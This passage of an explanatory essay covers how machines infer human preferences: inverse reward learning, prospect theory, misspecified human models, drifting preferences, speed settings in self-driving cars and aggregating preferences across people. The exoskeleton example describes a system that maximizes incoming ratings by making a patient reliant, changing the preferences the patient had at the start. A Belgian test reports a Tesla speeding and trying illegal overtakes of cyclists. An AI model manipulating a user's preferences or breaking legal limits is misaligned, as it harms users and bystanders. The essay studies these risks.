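They choose differently when roadworks lengthen the steady route to 32 minutes and the only alternative is a back road that is equally likely to take 28 or 50 minutes. A trip still counts as late after 30 minutes, and the CPT rider has the median parameters and regards 25 minutes as normal.

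| Explanation | Score of steady route | Score of back road | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes lateness | −62 | −54 | Back road |
| Follows CPT | −12.5 | −20.6 | Steady route |

If the car wrongly infers that a rider with a train to catch follows CPT, the rider will certainly miss the train, although the back road would have given them a 50% chance of catching it. The views described so far depend on this inference to different degrees. With a learned reward function, the mistake affects every later trip, while a robotic arm under shared control mostly needs to predict the next movement.

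### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning has had the same problem from the start: many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. In 2000, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* described all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and identified the existence of so many as a key issue.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is best. Neither does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where Φ is any function of the state, because the added terms cancel from one step to the next. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) builds on a proof that two reward functions rank all policies the same way only if they differ by positive scaling, shaping, or changes that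 do not affect the expected reward of each action.

Other differences matter because they change what the rider would want on another road. A rider who always chooses perfectly will take the steady route whether their lateness weight is −11 or −1,000, but on a road with a 1% chance of a jam, a rider with a weight of −11 would want the fast route and one with a weight of −1,000 would not. Random errors help to tell such riders apart. At β = 0.5, a rider with a weight of −11 takes the steady route 51% of the time and one with a weight of −30 takes it 73% of the time, so the frequency of the choice shows how strong the preference is. Skalse and Abate point out that noisily rational behaviour, if the model is correct, determines the ranking of all policies, whereas optimal behaviour usually does not.

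Varied evidence also helps. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that if a person's choices are random in a particular mathematical way, observing that person under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, resolves the ambiguity. But the observer must know how the person turns preferences into choices.

### When the way of choosing is also unknown

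Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that requirement in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skills and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and must infer p and R from it. To isolate this problem, they assume the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so watching for longer can't help.

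A short proof shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, namely one that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. An earlier theorem about corrupted rewards then implies that, whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the worst possible loss.

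The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are very short:

| How the rider chooses | What the rider wants | What the car should do to help |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed policy, whatever the reward | Nothing | Anything |
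| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what they already do | Copy the rider |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Not to do what they already do | Anything the rider would not do |

A program for any of these explanations needs only the policy and a few extra instructions. No explanation can be much shorter, because each must contain enough information to produce the policy. The last row reverses both the reward and the planner, which leaves the behaviour unchanged. This can be done to any explanation, so for a sensible account of the rider there is another of about the same length in which the rider wants the opposite.

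Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones because it must specify which choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such details. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and a person's own judgements may change.

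This is the weakest step, and they present it as a conjecture. A sensible account may be long and still be the shortest one available, if people's behaviour is complicated because wants and biases produce it. Reasoning like theirs would also suggest that simplicity cannot help physicists separate the laws of nature from the starting conditions of the universe. This objection does not apply to the reversed twin, though, because it is about as short as the sensible account.

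The modest assumption that people choose what they want more often than what they don't want is enough to exclude the twin. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption, since it defines what counts as reasonable and no observation can establish it. They hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will settle the rest. Working systems already contain such assumptions. In the earlier coffee example, the weight on time above the laptop could be 0, −1 or −4 but never positive, and the robot modelled its owner as noisily rational.

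Varied evidence cannot replace these assumptions, but it becomes useful once they are in place. Asking the user doesn't remove the need for assumptions either, because an answer such as "I hate being late" is also behaviour, and the car can learn from it only if people usually mean what they say.

Researchers have also tried to learn the planner from data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites an attempt by Rohin Shah and colleagues to learn people's biases and rewards in two separate steps, which ran into significant practical difficulties. The planner may also change as a person gains experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) therefore drops the common assumption that the person's policy is fixed and infers the reward of someone who is still learning, without requiring them to be noisily optimal.

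### How much a wrong model costs

No model of human choice will ever be exactly right, so it matters greatly whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Two groups have studied this mathematically and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first show that a small error in the assumed model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a hypothetical person who differs arbitrarily little from the model, but whose inferred reward weights have a squared error more than half the largest possible. The construction is contrived, because it alters the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data.

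Under a further condition, they prove a reassuring bound:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · D

Here θ* is the true set of weights, θ̃ is the inferred set, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the person's real choices differ on average from the model's predictions. The constant c reflects how sharply the logarithm of an action's probability curves as the weights change. The condition rules out cases where an action becomes less likely as a weight rises and then more likely again. Hong and colleagues admit that such cases can occur even in a simple navigation task. The bound is on the squared error, so halving D lowers the limit on the error itself by only about 30%.

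Their experiments support the optimistic result. They simulated people in grid worlds who underestimated the role of chance or were short-sighted, and players of a moon-landing game who misjudged the lander's thrust or had not finished learning. In all cases, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the assumed model. They also recorded 10 real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players. As they shifted the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards the imitation, the inferred reward steadily improved.

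Some improvement was inevitable, since a model identical to the person has no modelling error. The absence of sudden jumps along the way is more informative. But the unknown reward was only one number, the position of the landing pad, which left much less room for confusion than a rider's preferences would.

Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward can be very far from the true one if the assumed discount factor, or the model of how the environment responds, is even slightly wrong. Small changes in the observed behaviour can have the same effect.

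Potential shaping shows how a small error in the assumed discount factor can distort inferred preferences. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9, and a candidate reward function gives 900 points for entering a state and takes away 1,000 for leaving it one step later. These amounts cancel, because 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so the learner cannot tell from behaviour whether they belong in the reward function. If the true factor is 0.91, entering the state results in a net loss of 10 points, which could outweigh a real preference worth 1 point.

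The two groups disagree partly because they measure error differently. At β = 0.5, riders with lateness weights of −9.9 and −10.1 take the steady route 49.9% and 50.1% of the time. Hong and colleagues compare the weights directly, so they treat these riders as nearly identical. Skalse and Abate compare how the rewards rank policies, which makes the riders opposites when the choice is between these two routes, although a wrong guess would leave either rider worse off by the equivalent of a hundredth of a minute. Still, Skalse and Abate are right that similar weights can lead to opposite rankings. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which rarely exists in practice, and leave open how often their further condition holds.

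If a car's reward can include only minutes and lateness, it cannot contain cancelling terms like the 900 and 1,000 points. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their results, provided the restricted set still includes the true reward.

They also confirm that assuming the wrong β, a common error, is harmless in theory, because the learner gets the scale of the reward wrong but still ranks policies correctly. This no longer holds if the designer fixes one of the weights. Suppose a rider has a lateness weight of −30 and β = 0.5, and so picks the steady route 73% of the time. A car that fixes the weight on minutes at −1 and assumes β = 1 will infer a lateness weight of −20.

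### Some errors are worse than others

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that treating a systematically biased person as noisily rational can be worse than keeping the initial belief about their preferences. Modelling the right type of bias helped even when its assumed strength was slightly wrong.

A biased person can also reveal more than a rational one if the model of the person is correct. In their driving example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they care about speed, but a short-sighted driver starts to pass on the right only if they care about speed. In 20 small random environments, almost every type of bias improved inference at some strength when there was enough data. The exception was a simplified version of prospect theory that distorted gains and losses but not probabilities. Knowing that a rider follows CPT may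 therefore prevent mistakes without making the rider's preferences any easier to infer.

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. If a rider taps "steady" because the app never displayed the fast route, the tap isn't evidence of how the rider feels about delay. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a robot that concludes a shopper likes flashy packaging, when in fact the shopper couldn't judge a cheaper package on its merits. In the worst case, the person's choice is the one they would like least among the options the robot assumes they had, and the robot learns the opposite of what they want. Other mistakes about the options do less harm, so designers who are unsure could deliberately err in the safer direction.

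The assumption of a single β fails when users neglect some features while demonstrating a task. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) therefore gives each feature its own β, so that demonstrations count as weak evidence about the neglected features. The robot also explains in plain language what it has inferred, so the user can spot mistakes.

### Noticing that no reward fits

Like the arm that knew of only two goals, a robot may have a list of rewards that doesn't include the right one. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot infer β along with the weights θ:

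P(θ, β | input) ∝ P(input | θ, β) · P(θ, β)

A high β fits best if the input makes sense under some θ. Otherwise, a low β fits best, and the robot learns little from the input.

Suppose the coffee arm's owner rejects an 8-second path that avoids the laptop and chooses a 14-second path, with 3 seconds above the laptop, because it keeps the cup away from a child. The robot has no feature for the child, so the choice looks bad under all three laptop weights. The last column below assumes that β is initially equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.01.

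| Laptop weight | Belief before | Belief after, β fixed at 0.5 | Belief after, β inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 81.0% | 36.1% |
| −1 | 33.3% | 18.8% | 33.1% |
| −4 | 33.3% | 0.2% | 30.8% |

With β fixed, the robot concludes that the owner probably doesn't care about the laptop. When it infers β, it gives a 96% probability to the low value of β and hardly changes its belief about the laptop.

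Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who guided a real robot arm as it carried coffee from a shelf to a table. When people tried to keep the arm away from a laptop, which the robot had a feature for, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right objective. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its confidence was low for every objective.

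The method failed when the person started in a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot became confident that the aim was to avoid the laptop. The robot made the opposite error when people were asked to keep the cup close to the table. The mathematically best path drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature. Combining all 12 demonstrations solved this problem.

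When a person corrects a robot by pushing it, the robot has to interpret the push while it is still happening. It compares the push with the smallest one that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount. A person who wants the robot to hold a cup lower pushes efficiently, straight down. A sideways push that happens to lower the cup suggests that the person wants something else, so the robot learns less from it.

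Another 12 people corrected the arm in a user study. When they corrected something the robot had no feature for, inferring β significantly reduced the error in its behaviour, and participants noticed less unwanted learning. When the robot had the right feature, the method did no significant harm. Participants did not think that the robot understood or completed the task any better, as expected from a method that detects unexplained inputs without explaining them. The researchers also assigned the preferences, so the study did not test people's own.

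Two limits of this approach matter for the car. A robot with many possible rewards will nearly always find one that fits, so it needs plenty of varied input to detect that something is missing. A low β also does not show whether the list of rewards or the model of choice is wrong. If the car's only feature is minutes, a rider who keeps taking the steady route will look random. The car could then detect that its model was failing, but it could not tell whether to add a feature for lateness or replace expected utility with CPT.

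### Testing both explanations on simulated users

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, from July 2026, compares these two explanations directly. Its hypothesis was that a learner assuming expected utility would mistake a user's attitude to risk for a preference about outcomes, just as the car might mistake overweighted probabilities for a strong dislike of lateness.

A simulated robot moved among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces, and could choose among seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. Each action in each scene was simulated 50 times to see what might happen, and the results were scored on five features: the smallest distance to a pedestrian, how far pedestrians had to move out of the way, progress towards the goal, smoothness and collisions.

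Three kinds of simulated user then compared pairs of actions. All had the same weights on the five features, with progress (0.30) and collisions (−0.25) the largest. The first followed expected utility, the second followed CPT with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, and the third had stronger distortions, including a loss factor of 3 instead of 2.25. Of the two learners, one assumed expected utility and estimated only the weights, while the other assumed CPT and estimated its parameters as well. The measure was regret, the value lost in new scenes when the learned model picked the action instead of the user's true model.

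When the user followed expected utility, the expected-utility learner had lower regret, because the CPT learner had to estimate parameters it didn't need. For both CPT users, the CPT learner's regret fell steadily as it saw more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's stayed higher.

Each learner therefore performed best when its own assumption was true. The wrong assumption made results worse in both cases, but the results don't show which assumption fits real people, because no people took part. Regret also tests only indirectly whether a learner recovered the weights. A learner with perfect weights that maximized expected utility could still choose differently from a CPT user and have high regret.

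The first CPT user also differs slightly from Tversky and Kahneman's typical person, because the study puts their parameters into a different weighting function. This function gives a 1% chance of a loss a weight of 5.7% instead of 4.0%, which probably exaggerates the difference between the learners when the main danger is a rare collision.

### What real users could show

Chan and colleagues explain that an inferred reward is hard to check with real people. Researchers would need to know the person's true reward, but they can learn it only by interpreting what the person does or says, which requires the assumptions they are testing. They can test predictions without knowing the true reward, by fitting two models to some of a person's choices and seeing which better predicts the rest.

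Choices can distinguish two models of a person's preferences only if the models predict different choices. If the chance of a jam on the fast route varies, a CPT rider with the median parameters switches to that route when the chance falls below about 2.3%. A rider who follows expected utility with a lateness weight of about −174 switches at the same point, so more questions about the same 20-, 25- and 60-minute trips would not distinguish the two riders. Kwon and colleagues' finding that most people built the stable tower has a similar weakness, because people who simply dislike watching a tower fall would make the same choice.

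A better question adds a risk that both routes share. Suppose the chance of a jam is 5%, so both of these riders prefer the steady route. Now suppose there is also an 80% chance that a closed bridge will make the trip take an hour on either route. Under expected utility, the bridge can't change the preference, whatever the weights, because it affects both routes equally. But the CPT rider now prefers the fast route by 0.6 points, because an 81% chance of a long delay feels hardly worse than an 80% chance, and the rider overweights the 19% chance of arriving early.

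Random errors make the answers harder to interpret. At β = 0.5, the bridge lowers the expected-utility rider's share of steady choices from 95% to 64%, because the choice now matters less. The CPT rider's share falls from 77% to 43%. A drop alone is therefore not evidence for CPT, but a clear majority for the fast route would be. Distinguishing 64% from 43% would take about 30 answers from one rider, far more than most people would give a car. Researchers could instead ask many people in a study, and include lateness among the features so that expected utility is tested fairly.

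Even if CPT performed best in such a study, it might not be the best model for a new user. The July 2026 results suggest that its extra parameters are a disadvantage when answers are few. A car might therefore do better starting with expected utility, or with CPT parameters estimated from other riders, and fitting them to the individual only as evidence accumulates.

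## Which preferences the system should serve

Even a machine that could predict every choice its user would make would need a rule for acting on those predictions. An insulin pump that copied a user who skips doses at weekends would skip them too. The pump could instead serve the preferences the user endorses, meaning those the user would keep after thinking them over with the relevant facts. Someone who skips doses out of forgetfulness presumably does not endorse the habit.

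### Predicting a bias and acting on it

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) raises the same issue. Kwon and colleagues' robot used CPT only to predict its partner's behavior, while the CPT learning algorithms make it the machine's objective. A designer can use CPT to predict what people will choose without making it the system's goal, just as a doctor can expect a patient to refuse an injection and still recommend it.

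In the two-route example, the steady route takes 25 minutes and the fast one takes 20, or 60 in a jam. The car's objective determines how much risk of a jam it accepts:

| What the car maximizes | Takes the fast route if the chance of a jam is below |
|---|---|
| Average time saved | 12.5% |
| CPT's value function, with true probabilities | 7.4% |
| Full CPT, with the median parameters | 2.3% |

If the chance is 5%, only the full CPT car takes the steady route, which is three minutes slower on average. It does so mainly because it weights the 5% chance as if it were 11%.

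The best argument for copying the rider's preferences is that the rider has to live with the choice. Someone who dreads a jam suffers on the fast route even on the 19 trips in 20 that go well, and a designer who dismisses this dread as irrational substitutes their own judgement for the rider's. A nervous rider may also take over from the car, which defeats the purpose of having it drive itself.

A distorted probability, however, looks like a factual mistake that the rider would want the car to correct. Over 200 commutes, the fast route would save 10 hours overall, although about ten of the trips would take an hour. Many riders who saw those figures would presumably choose it, but a rider who would miss a train on each slow trip might not.

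One compromise is to keep the value function, which describes how much losses matter to the rider, and replace the distorted probabilities with true ones. But this doesn't cleanly separate mistakes from preferences. A rider may treat a 5% chance as 11% because they distrust the software's estimate, sometimes rightly, and loss aversion depends on a reference point that may be only a habit. Still, the case for using full cumulative prospect theory (CPT) to predict people is much stronger than the case for building its distortions into a machine's goals, because a prediction only has to match what people do. To justify building them in, a designer would have to show that riders stick to their choice after seeing how often jams occur.

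### Passengers who want a gentler driver

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used driving style to test directly whether people want a machine to copy them. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile simulated track with a steering wheel and pedals. At a later session, they were passengers while the simulated car repeated some of the manoeuvres in four styles: their own, another participant's, a deliberately aggressive one and a deliberately defensive one. None of the students knew that one of the styles was their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings to make them harder to recognize.

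They scored each style's defensiveness from features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns. On average, people preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), and nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own in at least one of the four tests. In each test, 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The preferred style had a correlation of 0.86 with the style people thought was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with how they actually drove. One participant, watching a replay of their own driving, said that the car left more room than they would have.

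Only two of the four tests showed a significant difference on their own. In another, which involved changing lanes behind a slowing car and merging back, the average choice was more aggressive than people's own driving, because several participants had driven more cautiously than any of the alternatives. The main significance test used about 60 ratings from only 15 people, and the simulator did not move, so passengers could not feel the acceleration. The preferred style correlated highly with the perceived style, perhaps because people want a car that drives as they think they do, or perhaps because they assume that a ride they enjoy resembles their own driving.

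A larger survey partly supports the simulator result. Mehrdad Nojoumian and Jamie Craig asked 352 people about their own speed, lane changes and following distance, and then about how a self-driving car should behave. Most wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports that people who trusted AI and self-driving cars were an exception and wanted a car that matched their own driving. The support is only partial because the survey relied on people's descriptions of their own driving, which Basu and colleagues found to be unreliable, and did not include any rides, real or simulated.

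These findings are a problem for systems that researchers score on imitation. For example, a perfect copy of an aggressive driver would get full marks on Drive My Way's alignment score, even if that driver would be happier with a gentler ride. Asking drivers whether the car drives like them would not help either, because people tend to say yes about any ride they like.

Reward learning from demonstrations has the same problem, because it learns how people drive rather than how they want to be driven. Making the car gentler than its owner by a fixed amount, such as 10%, would not correct this, because the difference varied significantly between manoeuvres and was reversed in one case. Comparisons between rides are better evidence if people judge the rides as passengers.

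### Preferences that drift

Even an accurate record of how someone likes to travel goes out of date when they change jobs, have a child or get used to the car. The survey by Khan and colleagues includes few studies of users whose preferences drift. One is Kusherbaeva and Zhou's work on optimization for such users.

A simple way to follow a drifting preference is to let old evidence fade. Suppose the car's software considers only two kinds of rider, the relaxed one and the worried one from the earlier example. Before each trip, it allows for a small probability h that the rider has switched from one kind to the other:

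b′ = (1 − h)·b + h·(1 − b)

Here b is the probability that the rider is the worried kind, and b′ replaces b in the next update by Bayes' rule.

After ten taps in a row on "steady", a model that assumes a fixed preference gives a 99.9% probability that the rider is the worried kind. A model that allows the preference to drift, with h = 5%, gives 95%. If the rider then takes a job with flexible hours and starts to tap "fast", the fixed model needs eight taps to rate the relaxed kind as more likely, while the drifting model needs three.

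Forgetting makes the software more sensitive to noise. At β = 0.5, a worried rider whose preference has not changed still taps "fast" 27% of the time, so the probability of three "fast" taps in a row is about 2%. Over a year of commuting, such runs would probably mislead the drifting model a few times. A designer therefore has to guess how often people's preferences change before observing any changes.

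### Preferences that the machine changes

Tracking a preference makes sense if the change comes from the rider's life, but sometimes the machine itself causes it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add this possibility to the Markov decision process. The reward function depends on a parameter θ, which describes the person's current preferences, and the system's action a affects what θ will be at the next step:

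P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

An exoskeleton could have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it helps a patient relearn to walk and gives either light or full support each week. At first the patient wants to regain strength, and rates a week of light support at 5 and a week of full support at 2. One week of full support is enough to make the patient reliant on it. A reliant patient rates full support at 10 and light support at 3. The totals over ten weeks depend on which preferences do the scoring:

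| Preferences used to score the ten weeks | Light support throughout | Full support throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Those the patient has at the time | 50 | 92 |
| Those the patient had at the start | 50 | 20 |
| Those the patient has at the end | 50 | 100 |

An algorithm that maximizes the ratings as they come in will choose full support and make the patient reliant, although the patient would have objected at the outset. It will do this without being programmed to manipulate people, because full support produces a higher total. Software that assumes fixed preferences will record the change as growing satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues' main argument is that methods that treat preferences as static can reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want.

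Scoring by the initial preferences protects this patient but would also block welcome changes. Someone who fears stairs in the first week may enjoy them by the tenth, but the device would keep avoiding them. Scoring by the final preferences rewards the system for making a person easy to please. A short planning horizon helps somewhat. If the exoskeleton plans only one week ahead, it chooses light support, because 5 is more than 2, but it can't plan a course of rehabilitation. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for changing preferences and find that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious.

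The exoskeleton's incentive also depends on comparing ratings from two different states of mind. If the reliant patient rated full support at 4 instead of 10, the total would be 2 + 9 × 4 = 38, and light support would have the higher total. We cannot tell from patients' behaviour which number is right, because multiplying all of a reliant patient's ratings by the same positive number does not change what that patient would choose. The danger therefore exists in principle, but measuring its size in real devices requires experiments with people who use them for months.

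### Speed settings and the people outside the car

A rider's preference for speed can put other people on the road at risk, even though they had no say in it. In Drive My Way, an aggressive instruction lowered the driving score for one driver's profile from 95.10 to 84.02. The score combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions such as collisions and running red lights.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) lets drivers make this kind of choice on public roads. According to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026), US drivers can choose among modes that range from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", and the system can exceed the speed limit. In Europe, where the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving, it has two other functions. "Contextual Max Speed" adjusts the car's speed to the flow of traffic, and "Speed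 Offset" allows speeds above the legal limit. The maximum offset was 50% until November 2026, when the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce it to 10%, as Afonso reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026).

The driver pays the fine when the car speeds. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* describes how police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla driver for going 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver blamed the software, but the police replied that driver assistance technology "does not replace the driver".

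Tesla's position is similar. InsideEVs reports that, in Tesla's view, the car drives when using Speed Offset, but the human is ultimately in control and can take over at any time. RDW also holds that the driver remains responsible. According to Claims Journal, an Estonian official told Reuters that speeding was a concern but that Estonia had approved the system because responsibility stays with the driver. In June, when the margin was still 50%, a Swedish transport spokesperson expected Sweden to vote for EU-wide approval only if Tesla removed the speeding function.

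### A chosen speed or a misread limit?

A Belgian test shows how much the argument from driver responsibility depends on what the car displays. In July 2026, the Brussels road-safety group johanna.be drove a Tesla Model 3 for about 400 km over three days, mostly on streets with many pedestrians and cyclists. The car exceeded the speed limit on 16 of the 29 stretches of road with a 30 km/h limit and in five of 12 residential zones, where the limit is 20 km/h.

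On the 16 stretches where the car was speeding, its top speed averaged 44 km/h. Some coverage, including Lambert's *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones* (2026), gives this as the average speed, but Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026) explains that it is the average of the top speeds. johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) cites World Health Organization figures that a pedestrian hit by a car at 44 km/h is almost six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h. The extra speed saves the rider at most 38 seconds per kilometre.

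The likely cause of this result is a wrong speed limit, not a driver's preference. The testers had set the offset to zero and switched off Contextual Max Speed, so they had not asked for any extra speed. The car also displayed too high a limit, usually 50 km/h, on roughly 90% of the stretches. At the time, a driver could have caused almost exactly this result by choosing a 50% offset, which gives 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone.

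In some cases, though, the car evidently recognized the sign, because the screen briefly showed the 30 km/h limit before going back to 50. Tesla's system uses both cameras and map data to find the limit, and the fault may lie in the map or in how the software combines the two. The test could not establish which.

If about 26 of the 29 stretches had the wrong limit and the car was speeding on 16, then on roughly ten it showed too high a limit but stayed within the real one. Other traffic may explain this, since johanna.be found higher speeds where traffic flowed freely. The share of stretches with speeding therefore depends partly on how busy the roads were. The test also covered only one car, one software version and selected roads, so the 55% is not an estimate for Teslas in general.

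The car also repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids it, and the supervising driver had to stop several attempts. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the car did not show the correct speed limit on any of the six cycle streets tested. The headline is unfair to the findings, because johanna.be also reported that the car was generally cautious and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists, and often gave way to them.

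Tesla did not respond to Reuters' request for comment on the test. Its general position that the driver can take over at any time is less convincing here than when the driver chose the speed. A driver who sees "50" on the screen has less reason to intervene at 44 km/h, and would know to do so only by noticing the street sign that the software disregarded.

### Safety limits, the law and aggregation

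One proposed answer to such conflicts is to protect bystanders with a fixed safety limit that no preference can override, like the formulas whose weights never turn a violation into a success. The main objection is that someone has to choose the limit, and a plausible choice can miss the danger. Suppose a car must keep a minimum time to collision with everything it detects. On an empty street, it satisfies this rule at both 30 and 44 km/h. If a child then steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead, and the car takes one second to react and brakes at 7 m/s², it stops in time from 30 km/h but hits the child at about 38 km/h if it was travelling at 44. A stricter rule could account for people the car can't see, but a car that accounted for every possible child would hardly move, so any workable limit accepts some risk to bystanders to save the rider time.

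When authorities set a speed limit, they have already weighed a rider's hurry against other people's safety. Brussels made 30 km/h the default in most of the region in 2021, and a car that obeys this limit does not have to weigh its rider's hurry against a child's safety. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) takes this view, and in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) it calls on governments to reject two of Tesla FSD's speed functions. The argument for allowing some margin is that a car that keeps strictly to the limit may disrupt faster traffic. EU member states may vote on the system on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

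The stronger objection to relying on the law is that the system must correctly identify what the law requires at each place and time. The new 10% cap would not have prevented the speeding in Brussels, since a car that registers the limit as 50 km/h may still drive at 55. Limits that vary with the time of day are also difficult. In an Australian trial of Tesla's system, researchers had to intervene more than 90% of the time at limits such as those for school zones, and the car once applied a school-zone limit in the evening (University of Queensland, 2026). The European Union does not require speed-assistance systems, which help drivers keep to the limit, to interpret limits better than an average driver does. That standard is reasonable for a system that advises an attentive driver, but less so for one that sets the speed itself.

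The law also leaves many choices open, such as how gently to brake or how much room to leave beyond the legal minimum. For these, a designer could combine the preferences of everyone affected:

score(a) = Σᵢ λᵢ·Uᵢ(a)

Uᵢ(a) is how much person i values action a, and λᵢ is the weight the designer gives that person. Suppose a rider values a brisk pass through a street at +1, and each of 20 residents values it at −0.1. With equal weights the total is −1, so the car goes gently. If the rider's value were +3, the total would be +1, and the car would go briskly. The main objection to aggregation is that we cannot tell from behaviour whether the rider's value is +1 or +3, as with the exoskeleton patient's ratings.

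Using only rankings avoids having to compare how strongly people feel, but it creates other problems. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. This result doesn't apply to some simpler choices. If three people in an office want 19, 20 and 25 degrees, and each prefers temperatures closer to their own ideal, the median of 20 would beat any other temperature in a majority vote. Using the median also gives nobody a reason to exaggerate, whereas with the average, the third person could get exactly 25 degrees by claiming to want 36. But the median doesn't reflect how much each person minds, so it stays at 20 even if the third person is ill and the others hardly care.

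Most work on robots aggregates preferences only over users. Kim and colleagues' figures for the least satisfied 30% of users can show whether a policy neglects some users, but not whether it neglects pedestrians, who do not label any recordings. A carmaker could survey the residents of a street, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give their answers relative to its customers', and it has a commercial reason to favour the customers. Legal limits are therefore a better starting point for speed, although they are difficult to read correctly. Aggregation is more useful for choices within those limits, especially when the people affected all use the same machine.

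## How to act while the preference is still in doubt

An autonomous car often has to choose a route before its rider's preference is clear. Suppose its software assigns a 90% probability to the rider caring only about average travel time and a 10% probability to the rider being in a hurry. For a hurried rider, each minute beyond 30 counts as four, so a 60-minute trip counts as 30 + 4 × 30 = 150 minutes. If the fast route takes 20 minutes 90% of the time and 60 minutes otherwise, it averages 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 150 = 33 weighted minutes for a hurried rider.

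| Route | Relaxed rider (90%) | Hurried rider (10%) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 24 | 33 | 24.9 | 33 |
| Steady | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Whichever suits the rider | 24 | 25 | 24.1 | 25 |

The fast route has the lower average cost, by six seconds, so a car that minimizes average cost takes it. If the car instead guards against the worst plausible case, it takes the steady route. It could also ask the user which they prefer, since knowing the preference perfectly would reduce the average cost to 24.1.

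### Averages, worst cases and tails

The simplest rule is to act on the average. As with the coffee arm's average weights, this means planning for one average rider, who here counts each late minute 1.3 times. Over many trips the rule gives the lowest total cost but spreads it unevenly. Of ten riders, nine save a minute each on the fast route and the hurried one loses eight.

The worst-case rule protects the hurried rider, but it doesn't account for how likely each case is. Suppose one rider in a thousand has no problem with the fast route but gets so carsick on the steady one that it is as bad for them as losing 60 minutes. The steady route's average loss rises by only two seconds, but its worst case is now 60 minutes, so the car switches to the fast route and the hurried riders lose their protection.

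The worst-case rule becomes less useful as the designer considers more possible riders, because a longer list contains more objections. One rider may dread the tunnel on the fast route, and another may be furious if the car does not leave at all. If penalties are capped at 100 and every option reaches the cap for some plausible rider, all the options tie and the rule cannot choose between them.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the two rules. It is the average cost over the worst share α of the possibilities, which one can also write as

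CVaR_α(X) = max E_q[X]

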